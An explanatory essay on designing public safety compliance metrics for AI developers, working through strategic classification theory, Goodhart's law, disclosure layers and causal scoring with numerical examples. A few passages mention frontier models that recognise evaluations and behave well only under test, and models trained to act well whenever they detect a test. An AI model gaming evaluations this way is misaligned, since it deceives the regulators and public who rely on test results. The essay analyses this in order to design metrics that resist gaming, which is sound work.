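# Compliance metrics for AI developers that stay informative when fully public

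## What it means for a public compliance metric to stay informative

A compliance metric is a number or verdict that a regulator, an auditor or the public uses to judge whether a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) meets a safety requirement. Examples include the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses, the number of serious incidents in a year, and a pass mark in an audit. Regulators rely on such metrics because they cannot observe safety directly, and because published figures let outsiders compare companies. But a company that knows how the regulator calculates a metric may be able to improve its result without making its systems any safer.

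Three parties have a stake in a compliance score. The developer builds the system, knows the most about it and wants a good score. The regulator or auditor writes the rule, gathers the evidence and issues the score. The public, which here includes customers, insurers and investors, acts on the score and bears much of the harm if it is wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which independent auditors examine confidential material inside a company and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The paper argues that publishing everything would not be an adequate substitute, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

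This section distinguishes true safety, measured features and the score. True safety is how rarely a developer's systems cause harm in actual use. Measured features are what an assessor can observe, such as answers to test questions or incident reports. The score is the result of applying a rule to those features, such as a weighted sum or a pass or fail. In *The algorithm game* (2018), the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky describe scoring systems in general this way: the designer uses proxies to estimate a quality that is hard to measure, the subjects change their behaviour to get better treatment, and the designer corrects the rule in response.

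### Accuracy before publication, information after it

A developer has true safety *s* and measured features *x*, and the rule *f* gives it the score *f(x)*. The rule is accurate on past data if *f(x)* closely matches *s* in old records. Once the regulator announces *f*, developers choose new features *x′* with the rule in mind, and their true safety may also change, to *s′*. The metric is informative if *f(x′)* still separates developers with high *s′* from those with low *s′*.

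*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) sets out the standard model of what computer scientists call strategic classification. The assessor commits to a rule and announces it, and the subjects see the rule before they choose which features to present. Records from before the announcement don't show how subjects respond to the rule, so collecting more of them does not help.

A hypothetical case shows how much the two properties can differ. A regulator sends 100 dangerous requests to each of six developers' chatbots and counts the refusals. A chatbot passes if it refuses at least 80. Its true safety is the percentage of all dangerous requests it refuses in real use. The regulator then publishes the requests, and before the next round every developer trains its chatbot to refuse exactly those.

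| Developer | True safety, both rounds | Score before publication | Score after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| B | 88 | 90 | 98 |
| C | 82 | 81 | 97 |
| D | 70 | 72 | 97 |
| E | 55 | 57 | 98 |
| F | 48 | 46 | 96 |

In the first round, the score ranks all six developers correctly and passes only the three whose true safety exceeds 80. It correlates almost perfectly with true safety (above 0.99). In the second round, everyone passes and the correlation is zero. Developer F, whose chatbot complies with more than half of the dangerous requests in real use, scores 96, the same as developer A.

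High scores from every developer do not prove that a metric has failed. If D, E and F had rebuilt their chatbots so that each refused 90 per cent of dangerous requests in real use, all six developers would pass and deserve to. The scores could look much the same if those three had only prepared for the test. Checking whether a metric has stayed informative therefore requires a second measurement of safety that the developers were not preparing for.

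### Goodhart's law, gaming and improvement

The second round illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that any regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In the invented case, the regularity is the close match between refusals in the test and refusals in use, and the pressure is the pass mark.

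The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the catchier version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, an essay in the newsletter Back of Mind, argues that this version cannot be right as a general statement and that Goodhart can hardly have meant it, because he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting. Goodhart's own sentence describes a tendency, without specifying which regularities collapse or how fast. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways a metric can fail under pressure, so one remedy is unlikely to cover them all.

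Whether a rising score is bad news depends on how the developer raised it. Gaming raises the metric without changing true safety. The developers in the table did this by training their chatbots on the published wording, and a differently worded request for the same poison recipe would still get an answer. Improvement raises the metric by raising true safety. For example, a developer might find the kinds of dangerous request that its chatbot still answers and retrain it until it refuses new examples too, which also raises the test score. Podimata makes the same distinction with school pupils, who can raise their class rank by moving to a weaker school or by studying more.

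Gaming in this sense can happen without any intent to deceive. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) cites direct evidence that frontier models (the most capable current AI systems) can recognise when they are being evaluated, and warns that a model can come to perform well under test conditions even if no engineer asked for it.

The definition also counts as gaming some changes that make a score more accurate. Suppose a chatbot uses unusual wording to refuse dangerous requests, and the regulator's grading software mistakes the refusals for compliance with the requests. The developer changes the wording and the score rises. This is gaming under the definition because the chatbot is no safer, but the score is now more accurate. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, regard such changes as useful corrections of the assessor's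 error. They object only to strategic behaviour that makes a proxy less informative about what the decision-maker wants to know.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that a disclosure seriously raises the risk of harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold. The metric must be a loose proxy for what the assessor cares about. The disclosure must concern features that the subject can change. The subject must gain more from the better result than it loses by changing them. And the change must leave the subject no more deserving than before. If any condition fails, a regulator can publish freely. They concluded in 2019 that people can game an algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure.

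That conclusion carries over to AI developers only in part. Cofone and Strandburg had in mind people such as loan applicants, job-seekers and defendants, who cannot easily work out how a complex formula combines dozens of features, let alone change many of them together. An AI developer builds the model being tested. It can run a published test in private as often as it likes, and training adjusts all the model's internal parameters together towards whatever score the developer selects, so the developer can easily make coordinated changes that a loan applicant cannot. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology emphasizes this, and infers that every metric decays under enough pressure and should carry an expiry date. Its argument does not fully support that inference. The test in the table fails because its 100 requests are fixed and known in advance, which does not show that a measure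 would also fail if only real safety could change its result.

### What a regulator can publish, and when

In the invented case, publishing the metric was a single step, but a regulator has more choices. Cofone and Strandburg argue in their 2026 article that disclosure involves deciding what to disclose, when, to whom and on what legal grounds, rather than making a binary choice. For a compliance metric, these choices fall into six layers. The table shows when developers learn each layer under two arrangements.

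| Layer | In the refusal test | Full disclosure | Public rule with a private draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the metric | The regulator scores refusals | Before they act | Before they act |
| Rule and weights | One point for each refusal | Before they act | Before they act |
| Threshold | 80 points | Before they act | Before they act |
| Test items | The wording of the 100 requests | Before they act | After they commit |
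| Random draw | Which 100 requests from a larger pool, on which day | Before they act, or no draw at all | After they commit |
| Results | Each developer's score | After the test | After the test |

"Fully public" in the strict sense means full disclosure, where developers know the rule, the weights, the threshold and the test items before they act. Under a public rule with a private draw, the regulator publishes the procedure but picks the items or dates at random, and reveals them only after the developer has submitted its system. Everything may still become public eventually, but the two arrangements differ in when developers learn the items or dates.

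The problem with a private draw is that outsiders have to trust it. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) recommend randomness as a defence against gaming. For example, tax evaders cannot prepare for an audit if they cannot know whether it will come. They add that a draw is fair only if the operator cannot control or predict the outcome and is bound by it, since a computer can repeat a draw thousands of times until it produces the result the operator wants. A regulator that could predict its own draw could tip off a favoured developer.

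A layer can also be split into public and secret parts. Cofone and Strandburg noted in 2019 that banks and credit bureaus disclose which features they use but keep the exact weights secret. This gives less protection when the subject can try repeatedly, because a developer that sees its score after each attempt can work out the weights by changing one feature at a time.

### The case for publicity and the case for secrecy

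The oldest argument for making a compliance metric public is fair notice. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court called it a fundamental principle that laws must give fair notice of the conduct they require or forbid. It held the Federal Communications Commission's indecency standards vague as applied to two networks because the agency had not warned them beforehand that fleeting expletives and momentary nudity could count as indecent. A developer that failed a secret safety test could reasonably object that it had not been told what the test required or what it needed to fix.

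Publicity also disciplines the regulator. Outsiders who have the rule, the items and the results can recompute a score and catch mistakes. Those who have only the result must trust it, and Cofone and Strandburg's 2026 article gives reasons not to: decision-makers are imperfect agents of the public, and a warning about gaming is a convenient cover for a biased or carelessly designed metric. They propose that every decision-maker publish at least an error profile, which shows how often the system wrongly passes and wrongly fails its subjects and how those errors fall across groups. Nobody can use an error profile to game anything. Publishing the rules also makes favouritism harder. Kroll and colleagues ask for "procedural regularity", meaning that the authority fixes its rules before it knows whose cases will come up, announces them, and applies them consistently in every case. The Stanford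 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity quotes the philosopher David Luban making a similar point, that officials are most likely to write policies that could survive public view if they expect the public to see them.

Publishing a metric can even make it work better. A borrower who learns that lenders reward prompt repayment may start repaying promptly and so become a lower credit risk. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang et al., 2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by showing its algorithm to users who will respond strategically, including some in which the algorithm's predictions improve.

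The second round of the invented test illustrates the opposing case. A gamed metric can be worse than none, because the most dangerous developer receives the same certificate as the safest and the public becomes less cautious. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, an interviewer who notices that candidates have started wearing suits only to impress can discount the suits. A fixed formula cannot adjust in this way, so it fails for every subject at once. A regulator also cannot make test items secret again once they are public. Even Kroll and colleagues, who want public accountability, accept that the process for choosing tax audits and airport searches may have to be partly opaque.

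AI evaluators have accepted the risk of gaming as a reason for secrecy. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that it kept details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only a selection of results. It also restricted sensitive and national-security information, which is a separate reason to withhold test items that describe how to do harm. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent wherever feasible, but they also want audit criteria to be protected against gaming. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret, gameable proxy is sometimes the best society can do, because an accurate one that nobody could game would be too difficult or expensive to devise.

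The two cases conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different parts of the metric. Fair notice and consistent treatment require publishing the rule and the threshold in advance. Recomputing a score requires the items and the draw, but these can be published after the test. In the refusal test, gaming required seeing the items in advance. A public rule with a draw kept private until after the test would give each side most of what it asks for.

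Using new test items each year would not settle whether higher scores reflect improvement or gaming, because developers who know the procedure and have seen last year's items can still train on requests of the same kind. The regulator should welcome this training as improvement if its pool of test items covers the dangerous requests that people make in real use, but if the pool is narrow, the training is gaming on a larger scale.

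A regulator choosing a metric needs to know whether a developer can raise its score without becoming safer. If so, the regulator needs to compare the cost of faking a good score with the value of a pass, and to find out whether faking costs an unsafe developer more than honest compliance costs a safe one. It also needs to know how unpredictable it can make the choice of items, dates or systems to inspect while keeping the rule itself public.

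## Theory: how the cost of gaming decides what a published score reveals

A developer that can raise its score without becoming safer has a reason to do so only if a pass is worth more than the faking costs. The theory of strategic classification starts from that comparison. Its standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which describes a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. For a compliance metric, Jury is the regulator and Contestant is a developer. The game has three steps:

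1. The regulator publishes a rule *f*, which turns any set of features *x* into a pass (+1) or a fail (−1).
2. The developer, whose true features are *x*, presents the features *y* that maximise *f(y) − c(x, y)*, where *c(x, y)* is the cost of making *x* look like *y*.
3. The regulator's payoff is the share of developers whose verdict matches what they deserved before any faking.

A pass is worth 2 more to a developer than a fail, so a developer that would otherwise fail will fake a pass if doing so costs less than 2, and it will choose the least costly way. A developer that already passes changes nothing. The regulator can predict these responses, so it looks for the rule that will be most accurate after developers have responded.

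Hardt and colleagues hoped to find public rules about as accurate as secret ones. They did not consider secrecy a robust defence, since details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Their model treats every change of features as gaming, so no developer in it becomes safer by changing its features. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) object in *Causal Strategic Classification* that this assumption rarely holds. Improvement depends on causal features, those that affect the true outcome, which the next section covers.

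### A threshold that allows for faking

Suppose that developers' true safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a developer counts as safe at 0.5 or above. Without faking, each developer's score equals its true safety. A pass is worth 2 and faking costs 10 per point. Adding 0.2 to a score therefore costs as much as a pass is worth, so no developer will add more than that. This limit, the value of a pass divided by the cost of faking per point, is the developer's reach.

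If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5, every developer above 0.3 passes, and two in seven of those that pass are unsafe. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes passing not worthwhile for the unsafe developers. One with a true safety of 0.49 would have to spend 2.1 to get a pass worth 2. A developer at exactly 0.5 breaks even, and every developer above that gains by passing. All the safe developers therefore pass and no unsafe ones do, even though everyone knew the rule beforehand.

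The verdict is now fully informative, but the score is less so, because developers whose true safety is between 0.5 and 0.7 all score 0.7. A customer cannot tell which of them is safer.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proves a related result for agents who report a probability and receive a payment that rewards accuracy. An agent who exaggerates to win approval loses part of the payment. At a certain report, this loss equals the value of approval, and approving every report at or above that level sorts the agents as well as if their beliefs were visible. The payment scheme creates the gaming cost, whereas the regulator in the standard model has to take that cost as given.

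Raising the threshold stops working once it reaches the top of the scale. If faking cost every developer 3 per point, each could raise its score by up to 0.67, so even with a threshold of 1, every developer with a true score above 0.33 would pass. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give the example of judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the required number rises until it exceeds what a study can hold.

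### Unequal gaming costs

Now suppose that half of the developers at every level of safety can fake their scores at a cost of 4 per point, while the other half still pay 10. The low-cost developers have a reach of 0.5 and the high-cost developers a reach of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.7, every low-cost developer with true safety above 0.2 passes. To keep out all the unsafe developers, the regulator would need a threshold of 1, at which high-cost developers pass only if their true safety is above 0.8.

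| Threshold | Unsafe share of those that pass | Share of safe developers that fail | Share of all developers misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 30% | 15% |

No single threshold correctly classifies every developer in both groups. Between 0.7 and 1, raising the threshold fails more unsafe low-cost developers and an equal number of safe high-cost ones, so the total number of errors stays the same.

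Unequal costs therefore do more damage than gaming itself. When everyone could fake at the same cost, the regulator could allow for it and make no errors. Even if that cost were 4 per point, a threshold of 1 would sort everyone correctly. The errors at the best threshold come entirely from the difference between the two reaches.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where people differ in their natural action (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. Likewise, if a pass in the safety example were worth 1 instead of 2, both reaches would halve, and the best threshold would misjudge 7.5 per cent of developers instead of 15 per cent.

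Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. Publicity can therefore do harm even if the rule itself reveals nothing. Once customers and insurers read a score that only the regulator used to see, the developer gains more from a good score and has more reason to fake one.

### Which features deserve the most weight

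Most metrics combine several features, and the cost of gaming each feature affects how much it should count. Suppose a regulator adds a developer's score on a published test to a score for its record of serious incidents, which outside inspectors check. Faking a point costs 1 on the test and 10 on the incident record. If both count equally, a developer that needs one more point will fake it on the test. If the incident record counts ten times as much, adding a point to the total costs 1 either way.

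For linear costs like these, Hardt and colleagues prove that the regulator loses nothing by making the weights proportional to the gaming costs. A feature's weight then does not depend on how well it predicts the outcome, and the regulator needs past data only to set the threshold. This result relies on a strong assumption, that a developer can let a feature with a high gaming cost decline and use the saved effort to raise one with a low gaming cost. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2025), the weights reflect both gaming costs and predictive value. The most accurate score underweights some features to deter distortion and overweights others so that the score is correct on average.

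A feature that costs every developer the same amount to fake can be more useful than one with a higher average cost. If every developer can fake a feature at 5 per point, they all have a reach of 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 sorts them perfectly. The feature in the table has a higher average cost, 7 per point, but no threshold sorts developers perfectly. A regulator should therefore give the most weight to features that are costly for everyone to fake, and be wary of those that only some developers find hard to fake.

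### What honest developers pay

Safe developers bear much of the cost of a raised threshold. When faking costs every developer 10 per point and the threshold is 0.7, the 40 per cent of safe developers who score below 0.7 must inflate their scores to get a pass they deserve, at an average cost of 1 each. Milli, Miller and colleagues define the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) as the average cost of passing across everyone who deserves to pass. Here it is 0.4, and it would be zero with a threshold of 0.5.

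They prove that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden. They argue that institutions should usually choose a rule between the two extremes. A threshold of 0.6, for example, would cut the burden from 0.4 to 0.1, but one in six of the developers that pass would be unsafe.

Unequal gaming costs make the burden unequal. With the mixed costs and a threshold of 0.7, the burden is 0.4 for safe high-cost developers and 0.16 for safe low-cost ones. Milli and colleagues prove that this gap never narrows as the threshold rises. They also studied 301,536 American credit scores, in which black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to score lower than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold for a loan widened the gap in burden between the two groups at every gaming cost they tried. They used real scores but assumed the gaming costs, so the study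 is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The high-cost group may include the most scrupulous AI developers. A company whose staff refuse to train on test questions has, in effect, a prohibitive gaming cost. If the passing threshold is 0.7, that company fails with a true safety of 0.6, while a rival with a true safety of 0.3 passes because it can easily fake a higher score.

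### Noise in the rule or the measurement

When the pass threshold is sharp, a developer just below it can gain the full value of a pass by faking a little. A regulator can reduce that temptation by making the chance of a pass rise gradually with the score.

In an example from Braverman and Garg, half of a population is qualified, a pass is worth 1, and an unqualified person can look qualified for 0.5. Every fixed rule is right only half the time, because the unqualified can copy the qualified. If the rule instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who do not, the unqualified gain nothing by faking, and the rule is right 75 per cent of the time.

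The same idea helps with the mixed-cost developers. Suppose the chance of passing rises linearly from zero at a score of 0.25 to one at 0.75. Adding 0.1 to a score then brings an expected gain of 0.4, which equals the cost to a low-cost developer of faking that increase, so no developer gains by faking. The rule misjudges 12.5 per cent of developers on average, compared with 15 per cent for the best fixed threshold. More importantly for a public metric, every published score is true, so outsiders can rank all the developers even though some verdicts depend on chance.

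This reliance on luck is a serious drawback. A safe developer at 0.6 fails three times in ten, and Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes. The regulator must also commit to keeping the lottery. Once nobody is faking, a threshold of 0.5 would get more verdicts right, but developers who expect the regulator to switch will start faking again. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik similarly find that the best rule a designer can commit to is less sensitive to manipulable data than a rule that best fits the data it produces.

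Noise in the measurement can have the same effect as a lottery. In a second version of the example, Braverman and Garg keep the rule fixed, but an unqualified person looks qualified half the time by chance. Accuracy is again 75 per cent, and the regulator has no exact figure that it might be tempted to use. They also study two groups with equal qualifications and different gaming costs. In their example, a single threshold judges the smaller group less accurately whether its costs are higher or lower, and enough noise to stop all faking makes accuracy equal for both groups. In some cases the noise also raises overall accuracy. These results cover only metrics with a single feature.

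For a compliance metric, a small random sample of test items would provide such noise. Drawing the sample privately would then both keep the items secret and prevent a developer from guaranteeing a pass with a little faking.

### The price of hiding the rule

Hiding the rule to prevent gaming can make it less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) compared the error rates of a rule designed to withstand gaming when it is published and when people have to infer it from decisions about others. They call the hidden rule's error rate minus the published rule's the price of opacity, so publishing the rule makes it more accurate when the price is positive.

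When a regulator keeps its threshold secret, a slightly wrong guess by developers can cause large errors. Suppose all developers can fake their scores at a cost of 10 per point, the secret threshold is 0.7, and developers guess that it is 0.69. Those with true scores between 0.49 and 0.69 raise them to 0.69 and fail. Those between 0.69 and 0.7 think they will pass, so they do nothing and also fail. The hidden rule therefore fails 40 per cent of safe developers because their guess was off by 0.01, whereas the published rule made no mistakes.

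In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations with artificial data, hiding the rule raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few decisions. The added error levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 decisions, even though people's estimates of the rule were very accurate by then. The researchers also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 records from the lending platform Prosper. In that simulation, the added error fell from about 9 points to 4 as applicants saw more decisions, and it was still 4 when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the hidden rule wrongly refused about half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have accepted.

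Hiding the rule can also help, because an unqualified person who guesses it wrong sometimes falls short. The comparison covers only hiding the rule, so these results support publishing the threshold but give no reason to publish the test items.

### How well the model fits AI developers

Much of this theory assumes a large population, but frontier AI has few developers. Hardt and colleagues give a formula for how many past cases are enough to place the threshold. By that formula, roughly 400,000 cases are enough to come within ten percentage points of the best possible accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, while 20 cases provide no guarantee. The formula covers the worst case, so a regulator would probably need far fewer, but the records of 20 firms would hardly be enough to place a threshold reliably.

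In a small industry, the regulator can study each firm's gaming costs. Separate thresholds of 0.7 and 1 would sort the mixed-cost developers perfectly. But companies could object to unequal treatment, and every low-cost developer would have a reason to pose as a high-cost one.

The regulator is also unlikely to know the gaming costs. Podimata notes that, with a few exceptions, work in this field assumes the decision-maker knows them. If a regulator sets a threshold of 0.7 believing that faking costs every developer 10 per point, but the true figure is 4, then 37.5 per cent of the developers that pass will be unsafe. If the true figure is 20, a fifth of safe developers will fail. Measuring these costs takes an experiment, such as the one in Kenya discussed later.

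Rough estimates of the cost of gaming may still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They deliberately gave the method inaccurate costs, then simulated how spammers would respond under the true ones. It beat a standard classifier that ignored gaming, even when there was only a little gaming. But all the simulated spammers shared one cost function, so the test did not cover spammers whose costs differ.

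How the cost of faking a score rises with the size of the deception may matter more than how high the cost is. The examples so far assume that a bigger deception costs more. But a developer that has the exact test questions can train its model on all of them, and the cost may hardly depend on how safe the model was to begin with. If this costs a flat 1 and a pass is worth 2, every developer will fake a pass at any threshold, so raising the threshold achieves nothing. The refusal test in the previous section failed in this way. Raising the threshold works only if faking a good score costs the least safe developers the most. Keeping the questions private until developers commit should help, because a developer then has to prepare for every request that might appear, and the developer of an unsafe model has more to cover up.

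All of these problems get worse as the stakes rise, and a pass could decide whether a company may sell its main product. If faking costs 10 per point, a pass worth more than 5 requires a threshold above the top of the scale. The regulator could reduce the value of a pass by replacing the single pass mark with graded consequences. It could also punish faking. A one-in-ten chance of detection and a penalty of 20 would add 2 to the expected cost of any faking, which is enough to stop it in the example and allow a threshold of 0.5. If detection were equally likely for everyone, this would deter both low-cost and high-cost developers.

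The model also lets developers act only once, after the rule is public, whereas real companies can lobby over its content. When faking costs every developer 10 per point, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would benefit every developer between 0.3 and 0.7. The unsafe ones would gain a pass, and the safe ones would no longer have to fake. Half of these developers would be safe and have a legitimate complaint about the burden, which would make the lobbying hard to dismiss. Developers would also have reason to lobby over the weights, since each gains from a rule that favours the features it can fake more easily than its rivals can.

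## Theory: indicators that can be improved only by becoming safer

The models in the previous section leave out the possibility that developers become safer in response to a metric. If a regulator could build a metric that developers could raise only by becoming safer, it could publish the metric in full and welcome any effort to raise it. To build one, the regulator has to know how developers' actions affect both the metric and safety.

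### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which every variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second. A small graph for an AI developer might look like this:

access controls → safety ← careful engineering culture → published safety papers

Access controls determine who can copy or alter the developer's models, and good ones prevent harm. A careful culture also prevents harm, and it leads staff to write papers about safety. The regulator can see the controls and the papers but not the culture. In past records, developers with strong controls were safer than average, and so were developers with many papers.

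An intervention changes one variable from outside and affects other variables only along the arrows. Tightening access controls makes a developer safer, but hiring writers to double its output of papers leaves its safety unchanged, because no path of arrows leads from papers to safety. Access controls are therefore a causal feature, and papers are a proxy feature. A proxy may share a cause with safety, as papers do here, or it may be an effect of safety, like the number of serious incidents in a year.

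### Gaming and improvement as a causal question

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causal graphs to define the difference between gaming and improvement. They compare a population's average true quality before and after it responds to a rule. If the average rises, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

In their example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule produces better engineers. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the rule produces only more contributions. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

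A regulator need not discard every proxy. In one example from Miller and colleagues, the rule scores only a proxy and people still improve, because changing the proxy together with a causal feature is easier than changing the proxy alone.

Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, give the more familiar example of recommendation letters. A letter does not make a student a better researcher, but becoming a better researcher may be the easiest way to get a better letter. In their simplest model, the student's split of effort depends on how strongly ability affects the letter. If a unit of work on ability adds ten points to the letter and a unit of faking adds one, the student puts ten times as much work into ability as into faking. If the unit of work on ability adds only a tenth of a point, the student puts ten times as much work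 into faking.

The same reasoning applies to a count of serious incidents. The count is an effect of safety, yet it can be a good public metric if preventing an incident is easier than hiding one. An indicator is therefore a good public metric if the easiest way for a developer to improve it is to become safer, which its place in the causal graph only partly determines.

Yan and colleagues prove that when every feature is upstream of the outcome, a single rule is both the most accurate and the best at encouraging improvement. When the features include effects of the outcome, as they do when indicators measure effects of safety, the two aims can conflict. The most accurate rule may rely on an effect that people can fake, leading them to put effort into faking it instead of improving.

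### Why past data cannot supply the graph

Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal graph. They show that a reliable method for designing such rules could be used to work out the direction of every arrow in the graph. Someone who knows which variables are linked, but not which way the arrows point, can take each linked pair A and B and use the method to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A affects B, a suitable rule exists and the method finds it. If B affects A, changing A cannot alter B, so the method finds none. Using the method once per link is enough to complete the graph. The proof assumes that people can always improve an effect by changing its cause in some way, which Miller and colleagues show holds for a broad class of models.

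Observational records alone generally cannot show which of two variables causes the other. A regulator therefore cannot fit weights to old data and expect them to encourage safety. Miller and colleagues add that their findings are "not hardness results per se", since experiments and background knowledge can supply the missing causal information. Their result means that somebody has to work out what causes what, even if the regulator never draws a causal graph.

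### How weights direct effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, take the causal knowledge as given and ask when a rule can use it. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among activities, and the evaluator sees only the features that those activities raise.

A developer, for instance, can spend its safety team's hours on repair or paperwork. An hour of repair adds 1 to "flaws fixed", and an hour of paperwork adds 3 to "pages filed". The regulator gives each fixed flaw a weight of 1. If each page has a weight of 0.5, an hour of paperwork scores 1.5 points and an hour of repair scores 1, so the team does only paperwork. If each page has a weight of 0.3, paperwork scores 0.9, so the team does only repair. The two score equally when the weight is one third, so a regulator that finds the pages useful can keep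 them in the metric as long as their weight is below that.

Reweighting cannot help when gaming and real work raise the same feature. Suppose an hour of real hardening, which makes a model refuse dangerous requests in general, adds 1 point to the pass rate on a published test, while an hour of training on the published prompts adds 4. Whatever weight the pass rate is given, a developer can replace an hour of hardening with 15 minutes of prompt training and get the same pass rate.

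Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general version. If an agent can swap a desired activity for a smaller amount of other activities without lowering any feature, any rule that never penalises a higher feature value will fail to induce the desired activity. If no such swap exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough. In this model, a regulator therefore gains nothing from a more complicated formula and has to measure different features if no weighted sum works.

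Their classroom example shows how adding a second score can make studying the better choice. An hour of studying raises a student's test and homework scores by 2 points each. An hour of cheating raises only the test score, by 3 points, and an hour of copying raises only the homework score, by 3 points. Studying is slower at raising either score alone, but matching the gains from an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so the student studies.

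The regulator in the prompt-training example could use the same approach. Suppose hardening raises the pass rate on five different tests at once, but a developer gaming them has to train on each test's prompts separately. Matching an hour of hardening then takes 75 minutes of training on prompts, so gaming is slower overall, although it is still four times as fast on any one test. The regulator could also publish all five tests but run only one, drawn at random after developers submit their systems. An hour of hardening would then add 1 point for certain, while an hour of training on one test's prompts would add 4 points with a one-in-five chance, or 0.8 on average. The extra tests don't help if a single trick raises all five pass rates, such as training a model to behave well whenever it recognises a test.

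These examples assume that every hour of an activity costs the same, which makes the response all or nothing. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) shows that behaviour changes sharply with the shape of the costs. If each further hour of one activity costs more than the last, developers mix activities. Under one standard cost of this kind (the square root of the sum of the squared hours), a developer facing the weight of 0.3 would still spend 47 per cent of its hours on paperwork, and would stop only if the weight were zero.

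Efthymiou and colleagues also examine agents who are unsure of the weights. Such agents prefer features whose weights have a high expected value and little uncertainty, and these may not be the features the evaluator cares about. If a regulator publishes the weight on pages but is vague about the weight on repairs, a cautious developer may choose pages. Regulators therefore have a reason to publish weights even apart from fairness.

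Even a causal feature can be the wrong one to encourage. Efthymiou and colleagues compare diet with cholesterol-lowering drugs, which both reduce the risk of heart disease, though a doctor may prefer patients to start with diet. Likewise, an AI regulator might accept that a filter on a model's answers prevents harm but still prefer developers to change the model itself, because someone who steals the model can run it without the filter.

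### Scoring only the causes

A regulator that knows which features are causal could ignore all the others. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice with a graph like the one above. The outcome depends on an observed causal feature and a hidden cause, which also affects a proxy. In the paper's lending example, income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment only because socioeconomic status affects both education and repayment.

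They prove that a rule using only causal features can avoid all errors once people are willing to change enough. One of their examples, adapted to AI developers, shows why. Developers' access controls are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Half of the developers have a careful culture, which is worth an extra 0.5 of controls. A developer is safe if its controls plus any such bonus come to at least 0. Careful developers are therefore safe from −0.5 upwards and careless ones from 0 upwards. Between −0.5 and 0, a regulator that cannot see the culture cannot tell whether a developer is safe.

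The regulator sets the bar at 0. Passing raises a developer's payoff by 0.5, and strengthening controls by one point reduces its payoff by 1, so every developer in the ambiguous zone finds it worthwhile to strengthen its controls to 0. Developers below −0.5, which are unsafe whatever their culture, leave their controls unchanged and fail. Three quarters of developers pass, and all of those that pass are safe.

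The alternative is the rule that best fits the old data, and it also counts published papers. The table compares the two rules. Góis and colleagues calculate the second column, and the first follows from the same set-up.

| Rule | Share misjudged if nobody responds | Share misjudged after developers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls only | 12.5% | 0% |
| Access controls and papers | 7.7% | 16.2% |

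The second rule fails even though nobody fakes a paper, because a developer with many papers can pass with weaker controls. A careless developer with the most papers passes with controls of about −0.36, so it stops improving them and remains unsafe.

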